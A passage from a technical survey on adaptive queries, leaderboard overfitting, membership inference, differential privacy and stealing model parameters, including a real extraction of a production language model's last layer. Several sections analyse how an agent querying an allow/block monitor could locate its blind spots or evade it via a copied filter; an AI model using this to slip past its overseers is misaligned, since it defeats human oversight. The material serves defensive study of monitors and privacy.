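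They also tested the Ladder against an attacker who submitted random guesses and combined them according to their scores. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed an error rate far below the true 50%, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. They then reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original, with a few swaps in the top ten between submissions too close to tell apart, so hiding the small improvements had very little effect on honest participants.

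The guarantee holds only if each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, with the Ladder, the test set size sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest a more conservative version that runs one Ladder for each rank on the board instead of one for each team, so it does not rely on nobody having a second account.

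### How many adaptive queries n examples can support

The Ladder gets its good results partly by leaving most questions unanswered. In the general theory, the overseer must answer every query to within some accuracy α, using n random examples from a population. Each query is a *statistical query*, a request for the average of some quantity over the whole population. The table shows how many queries the overseer can answer as n grows and α stays fixed, ignoring logarithmic factors.

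| Situation | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| All queries fixed in advance | exponential in n |
| Adaptive queries, exact averages | about n |
| Adaptive queries, averages plus noise | about n² |
| Adaptive queries, unlimited computing time for the overseer, limited variety of examples | exponential in n |
| Adaptive queries, unlimited computing time for the querier, no randomness in the overseer | about n |

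Until recently, nobody knew the best possible dependence on the accuracy α. Answering k queries takes about k/α² examples if every query gets fresh ones, and about √k/α² with the standard method of adding noise. In *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced this to about √k/α + 1/α² and verified their proof in the proof checker Lean. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million adaptive queries with an accuracy of 0.01 would take 10 billion examples with fresh data, 10 million with the older noise method and about 110,000 with the new one. The new result nearly matches the known lower bound, so little further improvement is possible.

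Steinke and Ullman (2014) showed in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient overseer can stay accurate for more than about n² adaptive queries. In their proof, the querier knows the population but not the sample. It encrypts each query so that the overseer can read it only at the examples it holds, and must therefore answer from its sample alone. The answers gradually reveal which examples are in the sample. The method resembles using hidden marks in copies of a TV series to trace which subscribers are leaking it. The querier can then write a query for which the sample is completely unrepresentative.

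Here, encryption hides the attacker's question from the overseer. An overseer with unlimited computing time could break it, and slow methods can answer exponentially many adaptive queries if the number of possible kinds of example isn't too large compared with n. But Steinke and Ullman show that even unlimited computing time doesn't help when each example has around n² yes-or-no attributes.

Later work found that the n² barrier survives when someone other than the attacker chooses the population, which prevents the attacker from planting secrets in it, according to *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026). This finding responds to the fair objection that real analysts don't know the population, or they wouldn't need the data.

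Cohen and colleagues studied overseers that use no random noise. A querier with unlimited computing time can work out how such an overseer would answer for every possible sample, then pick a query for which any answer rules out a fixed share of the remaining samples. After about n log n queries, only the true sample is left. Each secret random bit the overseer uses delays this by at most about one query. If the querier's computing time is limited, the overseer can restore the n² figure without true randomness by stretching a few unpredictable bits from its own sample into a long series that looks random.

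In practice, these numbers also depend heavily on how often the querier changes course and whether the examples are independent. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues gives an efficient method that needs only about r·log k/α² examples if the queries come in r batches and the analyst looks at the answers only between batches. The simulated analyst had two batches. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) describes a way to bound r from an analyst's code before running it. Cohen and colleagues report that with correlated examples, the limit can drop to about n queries even for an overseer that adds noise.

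### The tree of transcripts

Many overseers don't compute averages. A much simpler bound covers any overseer with a limited number of possible answers. Dwork and colleagues (2015) and Blum and Hardt both rely on this bound.

Suppose that any query written in advance has a probability of at most β of fooling the overseer. For a test set, being fooled could mean giving a model a score that is wrong by more than 5 points. The probability comes from the overseer's secret random draw, in this case of the test examples. Now suppose that a querier can follow any strategy against an overseer that answers "allow" or "block". The possible sessions form a tree.

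```
                      query 1
                  /             \
              allow             block
                |                 |
            query 2a          query 2b
            /      \          /      \
        allow     block   allow     block
          |         |       |         |
      query 3a  query 3b  query 3c  query 3d
```

The strategy determines the entire tree before the session starts. If the querier flips coins to make decisions, the same argument works for each possible outcome of the flips. After k verdicts there are 2^k places in the tree where the querier could be, each with one particular query attached. None of these queries depends on the overseer's secret. The secret only determines which path through the tree the session takes. So each of them fools the overseer with a probability of at most β, and the chance that even one of them would do so is at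 most the sum,

2^k · β.

The query the querier sends is one of the 2^k, so the same limit applies to it. The formula also covers longer answers if k counts all the bits the querier has seen.

For a test set with 10,000 examples and errors of more than 5 points, Hoeffding's inequality gives a β of about 4 × 10⁻²². An exact score can take 10,001 different values, which is about 13 bits, so the bound rises to about 4% after five exact scores. After six it exceeds 1 and is useless, which is why the Ladder publishes so little.

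It matters that k counts possible transcripts rather than average information. Dwork and colleagues point out that a limit of k bits on mutual information would still allow a failure probability as high as k/(2·log₂(1/β)). If β is one in a million, one bit of mutual information allows a failure rate of 2.5%, whereas one yes-or-no answer allows at most two in a million. As a replacement, they introduce *max-information*, the logarithm of the largest factor by which an answer can raise the probability of any particular dataset. It covers both short answers and differentially private ones, and its bounds can be added up over adaptive queries.

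### Ten verdicts, or a thousand

Suppose a monitor allows or blocks an agent's actions, and any fixed harmful action has at most a one in a million chance of getting past it. In a session of ten queries, the tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 queries, so the chance that any harmful action gets through is at most about 0.001. In a session of twenty, the tree contains just over a million queries, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

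The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. For example, a monitor might miss exactly one harmful command out of 2²⁰, chosen at random, and each of its verdicts on harmless commands might reveal one binary digit of that command's position. After k verdicts, the querier's best guess would be right with probability exactly 2^k/2²⁰. Most monitors' verdicts won't reveal this much, so a bound of 1 or more doesn't mean that an attack exists.

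If the session ends at the first block, a querier who is still in it has seen only "allow", so the tree has only one place for each query. A thousand queries give a thousand places, and the chance of a failure is again at most about 0.001. The querier gains nothing by adapting and could have written all thousand queries beforehand.

This protection disappears quickly if the monitor allows more blocks before ending the session. If the session ends at the second block, a thousand queries give 500,500 places in the tree, and the bound rises to 0.5. If it ends at the third, there are about 167 million places, and the bound guarantees nothing. Dwork and colleagues call the general version of this scheme SparseValidate. Its number of transcripts grows roughly as the number of queries raised to the power of the number of alarms allowed. For a thousand verdicts with up to twenty denials, as in Claude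 Code, the ceiling is about 138 bits, so β would have to be below 2⁻¹³⁸ for the bound to guarantee anything.

If a session ended at its first block, the 0.4% false-alarm rate of Claude Code's classifier would end about 98% of honest thousand-call sessions early, assuming errors are independent. A designer who wants to end access at the first alarm therefore needs a monitor that almost never raises a false one, or an easy way for a person to check the alarm and restore access without telling the agent anything new.

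### What a blind spot does to the bound

The tree argument works only if the failure depends on something random that the querier doesn't know and β holds for *every* fixed query. A test set meets both conditions because its examples are a random sample and Hoeffding's inequality applies to any model chosen in advance.

An AI monitor usually meets neither condition. A trained model with fixed weights and no randomness always gives the same verdict on the same input, so the probability that a given harmful command gets through is either 0 or 1. A developer's report that a monitor misses one attack in a million gives an average over the attacks in some test. Apollo Research's 7% for Claude Code's classifier is also an average over test attacks, so it can't be used as β.

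A developer could try to supply the missing randomness by training many versions of the monitor and secretly picking one for each session. This helps with commands that fool only a few versions. But the versions may share a blind spot, for example because none of their training data contained commands written in a certain style. A command in that style fools every version, so β is 1 for that command and the bound is vacuous even before the first verdict. Stopping at the first alarm doesn't help, because the command doesn't raise one. The querier might also find the blind spot without any verdicts, by experimenting on a similar model elsewhere.

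The count of bits also has to include everything else that reaches the querier, such as the written reason for a block or a visible delay when an action is suspicious.

### Little overfitting on Kaggle

The theory describes the worst case. In practice, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found little sign that people overfit to reused test sets. Their paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Several years earlier, in 2014, Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle's leaderboards as clear evidence of such overfitting.

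The most popular of the competitions examined in detail had about 35,000 submissions, and its public scores closely matched the final ones. A speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples, so a determined attacker could have learned most of the labels from the exact scores. Yet the best submissions did slightly better on the unseen examples than on the leaderboard. In an insurance contest, the leading submissions did overfit, but only by about one percentage point.

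Most of the exceptions are easily explained by test sets that were small or had strongly correlated examples. One competition had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 test examples that came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Their more sensitive statistical tests did find larger gaps than chance would produce in many contests, especially among the top submissions, so some adaptation probably occurred, but it was too small to matter.

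Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation. People who check only whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best ignore most of the information in the scores, so they behave as if the leaderboard were a Ladder.

Incentives probably matter too. Kaggle picks winners using examples nobody has queried, so a participant who overfits to the public leaderboard only hurts their own chances. An agent trying to get past a monitor gains from every error it finds, and so does a company that wants a high public score for its product. The Kaggle results are therefore weak evidence about anyone who benefits from a test's errors, though they are good evidence about competitors who want the test to be accurate.

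### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

The public website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Companies care a great deal about the ranking, and nobody corrects it afterwards with an untouched second test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

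This inflates scores even if nobody adapts anything. Every score contains some luck, and the best of many scores contains more good luck than a typical one. The researchers showed this by submitting two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or groups between them. The difference is well within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance alone can move a model several places. If that margin is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would be expected to score about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

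Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the same leaderboard and had complained to its organizers. That is a reason to read their broader claims about favoritism with some care, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

The same mistake can happen with a safety test. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 200 dangerous prompts and releases any version that fails on at most 3% of them. If every version has a true failure rate of 5%, each has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the failures are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the ten will pass. This can happen even if the developer is honest and never looks at the failures.

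The Arena also leaked its visitors' prompts to the companies whose models took part, and these were more useful than scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data. To measure how much such data help, they trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate test built to resemble the Arena, but had limited benefits on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had warned of the risk that models would overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

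Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would largely fix the selective reporting, because readers could see how many attempts a high score took. It would do much less about the leakage of prompts, which a company receives whether or not it sees a score.

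## Finding out what a model was trained on

A trained model can leak its training examples to anyone allowed to query it. Many overseers are trained models, so a company that trains a monitor on confidential incident reports needs to know what the monitor's verdicts reveal about those reports.

*Membership inference* means working out from a model's answers whether a particular example was in its training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. An attacker who has someone's measurements can't ask the model whether that person has cancer, but learning that the person's record was in the training data would reveal that they do.

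*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A referee draws random examples from some source and trains a model on them. The referee then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of the training examples or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must say which kind of example it received.

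### The likelihood-ratio test

Models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so the simplest attack labels an example a "member" of the training set whenever the error is small. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on 25,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. The attack was right about 60% of the time, but of the 1% of photographs with the smallest errors, only 48% were members. Some photographs are easy to classify whether or not the model was trained on them.

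Their own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack or *LiRA*, corrects for how easy each example is. The attacker trains a few hundred *reference models* of the same type on random halves of similar data, so that half of them have seen the example x and half haven't. Each reference model has some confidence in the correct label for x. After a standard rescaling, these confidences form two bell curves, one for each half. The attacker then queries the real model about x and calculates

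Λ = p(confidence | trained on x) / p(confidence | not trained on x).

A large ratio suggests that x was a member. The reference models can be reused for every example, because each example is in the training data of half of them. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for CIFAR-10. Training each one took about six minutes, for a total of roughly a day of computing.

Researchers have changed how they score membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a person's data was used to train a model. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. A better score is the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack finds) at a threshold where the attack wrongly flags very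 few non-members.

Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced reference models in 2017, calling them "shadow models", but their attack didn't adjust for the difficulty of each example. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.6%, only about four points below LiRA's. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 0.3% of the training examples, compared with 8.4% for LiRA.

The 8.4% figure can overstate the risk, because the share of LiRA's accusations that are correct depends on how many of the people an attacker checks were in the training data. If half of them were, about 99% of the accusations at this threshold would be correct, but if only one in a thousand were, about 8% would be correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found this kind of drop, and also found that standard measures against overfitting remove much of LiRA's advantage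 without reducing accuracy. LiRA's scores were still useful for ranking examples by risk.

### Language models

Training hundreds of reference models is expensive when each one is a language model, so most researchers have used attacks that don't need any. Several papers reported good results with these attacks, but many of the results came from a flawed comparison. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, so a classifier could separate the two groups by telling old articles from new ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, found 94.7% of the members this way at a 5% false-positive rate.

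Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data, its order and many intermediate versions. Using the version at step 97,000, they compared text from before that step with text from after it. The training order was random, so the two groups should differ only in whether that version had trained on them. As expected, word-counting classifiers did no better than chance at telling the groups apart.

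Six published attacks on five models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, did about as well as chance at identifying training data. The usual measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a random member of the training data gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The attacks all had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.

There are at least two possible explanations: the attacks may have been too weak without reference models, or there may have been little to find, because a language model typically sees each passage only once or twice among billions of others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running LiRA at large scale. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text from the C4 collection, using up to 50 million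 passages per model.

Both explanations were partly right. With 128 reference models per attack, LiRA clearly beat chance, but with normal training its AUC peaked at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. It was only 0.553 for the largest model, so bigger models were not always easier to attack. Training a model with 44 million parameters for two passes over half the text, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes over the training data.

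In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) extended the testing to larger models and later stages of training. They ran 18 attacks on the open OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, and matched members and non-members closely on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. Two attacks reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, compares the model's error on a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. When the researchers dropped the matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and others falling, so a badly matched test can miss real leakage or show leakage that isn't there.

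The results also varied widely by kind of data. For the more effective attacks, the AUC was 0.86 on purpose-built sets of math problems and 0.59 on everything else. On one set of grade-school problems, the five best attacks averaged 0.97 against the 32-billion-parameter model. Ordinary web pages about math were no easier to detect than other text, and the number of copies in the training data didn't explain the gap. The kind of data probably accounts for much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' result, since they tested only general training text. Membership inference on language models works poorly on a random web page but very well on some small, uniform collections. Many benchmarks and internal datasets are also small and uniform.

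### When the model returns only a label

One defense is to make each answer less informative. LiRA and most other attacks use the model's confidence scores, and a monitor that replies only "allow" or "block" doesn't reveal them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested how much withholding the scores helps.

With a single label, an attacker can do little more than guess that correctly classified examples are members. The accuracy of this guess is

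½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2,

so it depends entirely on how much the model overfits. To learn more, the attacker has to query altered versions of the example and see how much alteration it takes to change the label. In a simple linear classifier, the distance to the point where the label changes contains exactly the same information as the confidence score. The researchers expected something similar in neural networks, and found it. The table shows how often attackers guessed membership correctly when half of the examples were members.

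| Data | One label | Confidence scores | Many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Texas hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Visited locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |

Hiding the scores lowered the attacker's accuracy by at most about four percentage points, and in one case not at all, but the attacker needed many more queries. Matching the score-based attack on photographs took about 2,500 queries per example, and a combined attack that beat it took about 12,500. The attacks on other kinds of data used 10,000. At one commercial service's prices, 2,500 queries cost about 25 cents. Fewer than 100 queries were enough to beat the single-label guess by four points.

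A label that picks one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, but 2,500 such labels can carry about 8,300 bits. Limiting the size of each answer therefore does little to reduce total leakage unless the number of answers is also limited. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that a cap on queries would stop an attacker, who can open more accounts.

They also tested MemGuard, a defense that distorts the confidence scores without changing the label. It cut the score-based attack's accuracy on the hospital records from 84% to 50%, no better than chance, but left the label-only attack at 80.3%. MemGuard's designers had tested it only against attackers who didn't know it was there.

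These models were small and badly overfitted, as the accuracy of the single-label guess shows, and the experiments reported average accuracy, a measure that Carlini and colleagues later criticized. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks struggle to find many members at low false-positive rates. So the experiments are good evidence that hiding scores doesn't remove an existing leak, but they don't show how large the leak is in a well-trained model. Extra queries also have to be well chosen. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran an earlier attack that queried 100 randomly disturbed copies of each example, it did no better at low false-positive rates, but querying the kinds of altered copies used in training helped considerably.

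### Getting the text itself

Language models can also reproduce passages from their training data. Researchers usually measure this *extraction* by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) points out that they usually test one prompt on one model, while a real attacker can try many prompts on every version a company has released.

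They sampled 100,000 passages from Pythia's training data and varied the prompt length, the model size and the training step at which the model was saved. Longer prompts and larger models extracted more on average, but shorter prompts and smaller models produced some passages that the stronger setups missed. Using several saved versions of one model raised the yield by about half. Varying any two of the three factors together yielded two to three times as much as the basic setup.

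For personal details such as names and contact information, the best single setup succeeded 22% of the time, and several saved versions of the model together succeeded 33% of the time. Removing duplicate passages from the training data reduced the amount extracted, but combining attacks still helped. With a fixed computing budget, a mix of weaker setups that needed less compute extracted more than the most vulnerable setup alone.

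Part of this increase is automatic, because a count of passages extracted *at least once* can't fall as attempts are added. The personal details are a weaker test than the exact passages, since a model might guess a common name. The attacker also starts with the true beginning of each passage and knows the correct ending, so the figures are a better measure of what the models have memorized than of what an outsider could extract. Still, they are a clear example of composition across models, and a developer who tests each release separately will underestimate what the releases reveal together.

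Membership inference can identify training passages that are impractical to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that LiRA, a membership inference attack, rated most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. None of the 1,000 was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Paying once, or paying for every answer

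A developer can apply differential privacy at either of two points, and the choice decides what happens when queries pile up.

In **private training**, the developer protects the model itself. The standard method limits how much any one example can change the model at each training step, then adds noise to the combined change. All the privacy loss occurs during training. Every later answer is computed from a model that already meets the privacy guarantee, so by the post-processing rule, the bound on that loss stays the same however many adaptive queries the model answers, and even if the developer publishes the model.

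This holds only while the model stays fixed. If a developer trains five sizes of model on the same records, each with a privacy loss of ε, the total can be as high as 5ε under basic composition. Saved versions from a single training run add no further loss, because the usual analysis already counts every noisy step. Private training would therefore fully cover one of the ways in which More and colleagues combined attacks, but the developer would have to account for the privacy loss from the other models.

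In **private prediction**, the developer trains ordinary models and adds noise to the answers. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes the usual design, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and has the models vote on every query. One person's record affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote per query, and a little noise can hide that change. But each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, and when the budget is gone the system has to stop answering.

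*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) compares private prediction with private training on recognizing handwritten digits, with a total privacy loss of 1. With no probability of failure allowed, private prediction was more accurate for small numbers of queries, but private training overtook it at about 80. With an allowed failure probability of 0.00001, two private training methods did at least as well as private prediction for every number of queries tested. Private prediction was more competitive when there was little training data. The figure of 80 doesn't carry over to other systems, because the models tested were simple linear ones. The reason for a crossover does carry over, since private training has a fixed privacy loss while the loss from private prediction grows with each query.

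Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differentially private training and very strong regularization consistently reduced membership inference, and both made their models noticeably less accurate. To match the accuracy of an unprotected model with private training, they had to raise ε above 100, where the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. The best compromise was to train first on public data and use private training only on the sensitive data.

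That compromise assumes the public data need no protection. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee covers only the later fine-tuning. Its developers instead trained a 1-billion-parameter language model privately from the start. It was the largest open-weight model trained this way at the time.

### A budget for each word

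With private prediction, privacy loss grows especially quickly for text, because a model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and every token is an answer that adds to the loss. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with private fine-tuning, which adds to privacy loss only during training.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) measured what this does to an existing system called PMixED. PMixED protects private data by pulling each prediction toward that of a public model, and it has to pull harder if the same privacy budget must last for more tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% of the improvement that the private data would have brought without protection. When the budget had to last for a million tokens, it kept 1% to 3%.

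Their alternative limits mutual information. They form 128 overlapping subsets of the private text, with each record in exactly half of them, and train a small add-on model on each subset. One subset, chosen at random, is the secret. All 128 models vote on every token, and the system adds noise only if they disagree, since a unanimous vote would be the same whichever subset was secret. In tests with GPT-2-small, an old and small language model, this kept 98% of the improvement achieved without protection, for any length from 100 tokens to a million.

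Guarantees on average information can fail badly when queries are adaptive, as the locker example showed. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) solves this by having the system track what an attacker could have inferred so far and recalculate the noise before each answer. The limits on what each answer leaks then add up to a limit on total leakage, even if an attacker chooses every query. With Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's strictest setting, an attacker who starts with even odds can guess membership correctly at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens. By the same formula, the limit is about 61% after 100 million tokens, and there is no guarantee after about three billion.

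This is also a weaker kind of guarantee than differential privacy, because it averages over the random choice of subset. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a distinctive string in the private text and made the models memorize it. At a setting where an observer could not tell whether the secret subset contained the string, the system still printed it, about equally often in either case. Differential privacy would be stricter here, because it compares the output with what the system would produce if the record had never been in the data. Limiting what people can *infer* about the training data is therefore not enough for an overseer that has to withhold dangerous text.

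### Private prediction without a fixed end

Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023), in *Private Everlasting Prediction*, asked whether a system could keep answering queries privately forever. They first proved that if a system can do this using only its original training data, then a private training method exists that needs no more data, so hiding the model doesn't reduce the amount of data required.

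Differentially private training is impossible for some tasks. One of the simplest is learning a threshold from examples, such as the limit above which a monitor blocks payments. Without privacy, a handful of labeled payments give a decent estimate. With differentially private training, the number of examples needed grows with the number of possible thresholds, and no finite number is enough if the threshold can be any real number.

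The way out is to learn from the queries. Naor and colleagues' system works in rounds:

1. It splits its labeled examples into groups and trains a classifier on each.
2. It answers each query with a noisy majority vote. Queries on which the classifiers clearly agree use up very little of the budget.
3. At the end of the round, it relabels all the queries it has received so that they fit a single rule, and uses them as the training data for the next round.

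This works because the number of queries that each round can answer grows with the square of the number of classifiers. Suppose each classifier needs 10 examples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 1,000 examples give 100 classifiers, which can answer 10,000 queries. The answered queries become the next training set, which gives 1,000 classifiers that can answer a million queries. Each round uses fresh data, so the privacy losses don't accumulate on the original records.

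Later answers now depend on earlier queries, so the guarantee covers every query as well as every training example, but not the rule itself. Even someone who chose all the other queries and saw all the other answers could learn little about the remaining query.

The original method is generally too slow to run, although it is efficient for thresholds. It also needs a number of initial examples that grows with the square of the rules' complexity. More seriously for oversight, its accuracy depends on the queries coming from the same source as the training data, which an attacker's queries don't. The privacy guarantee still holds for such queries, but a few strange ones might ruin the next round's training data and make the system wrong for everyone else. Naor and colleagues suggest updating the system with fresh unlabeled examples from elsewhere instead of the queries, which prevents this.

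*Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (Stemmer, 2024) still has the system learn from its queries, but requires it to stay accurate even if only a fraction γ of them are genuine. Adapting the general method multiplies the initial data by roughly 1/(αγ), where α is the error rate the designer will accept. With a 5% error rate, that is about 40 times as many examples if half of the queries are genuine and 2,000 times as many if 1% are. For rules defined by a box around the accepted values, the paper gives an efficient method whose data requirement grows much more slowly as genuine queries become rarer.

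Stemmer also removed a hidden time limit from the earlier system. The allowance for failure, δ, has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of queries, and the amount of training data required grew slowly as δ shrank, so the system could not run forever on a fixed initial set. A somewhat weaker definition of privacy separates δ from the number of queries, so the amount of initial data no longer depends on how long the system runs.

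## Copying a model through its answers or its outbound traffic

A model's secrets include its training data and its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the parameters confidential. An outsider can try to calculate them from the model's answers, or train a new model to give similar answers. An intruder inside the company can try to send the parameters out as a file. How well a limit on queries or traffic works depends largely on how much information the attacker needs, which can range from a few bits to trillions.

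### Solving for the parameters

The simplest case is a linear classifier called logistic regression, which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used as their starting point. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a confidence p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b)).

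Anyone who sees the confidence can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b.

The attacker chose the inputs and can compute the left side, so each answer gives a linear equation whose only unknowns are the d weights and the constant. With d + 1 answers to sufficiently different queries, the attacker can solve for every parameter.

Suppose a fraud detector scores a payment by its size in thousands of dollars and the number of earlier complaints about the seller. It returns 11.9% for a payment of almost nothing with no complaints, 18.2% for a $1,000 payment with no complaints, and 26.9% for a payment of almost nothing with one complaint. Inverting the logistic function that produced these percentages gives −2, −1.5 and −1. The constant is therefore −2, and the weights are 0.5 per $1,000 and 1 per complaint, which is enough to compute the detector's score for any payment.

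Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy models trained on public datasets, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The attack would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform at the time. The cost doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, and the attacker can send all the queries in one batch, without adapting any of them to earlier answers. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took more queries, but after 11,125 the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time.

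A copy also lets the attacker do adaptive work in private. An earlier attack on a face recognition model used about 20,600 adaptive queries to reconstruct one recognizable face from the training data, so reconstructing all 40 people's faces would have taken around 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the model with 41,216 queries fixed in advance, then ran the adaptive search on the copy. The results looked the same, and the model's owner could not have noticed or stopped the search.

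As with membership inference, returning only a label slows the attacker but doesn't stop the leak. Recovering 41 parameters at 32 bits each takes at least 1,312 yes-or-no labels, since each label reveals at most one bit. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. Outsiders can also imitate commercial safety filters from their verdicts, and a copy of a detector often helps someone evade the original.

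### The last layer of a production language model

Solving for a whole language model is far beyond these methods. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer of models that OpenAI was selling.

A language model turns a prompt into a list of h internal numbers, where h is the model's *width*. Its last layer then multiplies them by a large matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary:

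scores = W · (internal numbers).

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The open model LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each answer is a list of 32,000 scores, and each list is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W. After 4,096 independent lists, any further list is therefore a weighted sum of the earlier ones.

An attacker can therefore find the width by collecting lists until further lists add nothing new. On Pythia-1.4B, the number of independent lists rose with the number of queries until it levelled off at 2,048, the model's true width. Slightly more than 2,048 answers are enough to find the width almost exactly, though a single answer reveals nothing about it. Because of rounding errors, the researchers had to look for a sharp drop in the strength of new directions instead of an exact stop. The method's one clear miss was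 on GPT-2 Small, where it found a width of 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

An attacker can also recover W from the same lists, except for an unknown h-by-h matrix multiplied into it. Carlini and colleagues proved that no attacker can determine this matrix from the scores alone, because the earlier layers could compensate for any change to it.

OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of only the top five tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called *logit bias*. Each feature has legitimate uses, but a customer could combine them over many queries to rebuild the full lists of scores.

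With OpenAI's permission, the team found that OpenAI's ada model had a width of 1,024 and its babbage model 2,048. Recovering the whole last layer took fewer than 20 million queries and $4 for ada, and fewer than 40 million queries and $12 for babbage. The team also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the team not to publish them. The team estimated that extracting the last layers of these two models would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000, and chose not to do so.

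The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million parameters, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, because they are not linear, and no immediate practical consequence of someone extracting the last one. The result mattered because nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a deployed language model.

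OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's suggestions included removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, and refusing requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities. Refusing the combination keeps both features and makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Developers could also add fake dimensions filled with random noise to the last layer, so that an attacker measures the wrong width.

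Limiting the number of logit-bias queries has two drawbacks. If the company sets the limit according to the model's width, the limit reveals the width. And because one attacker can open many accounts, the company has to count all customers' queries together, which requires keeping records that create a privacy risk.

### Networks that return only a label

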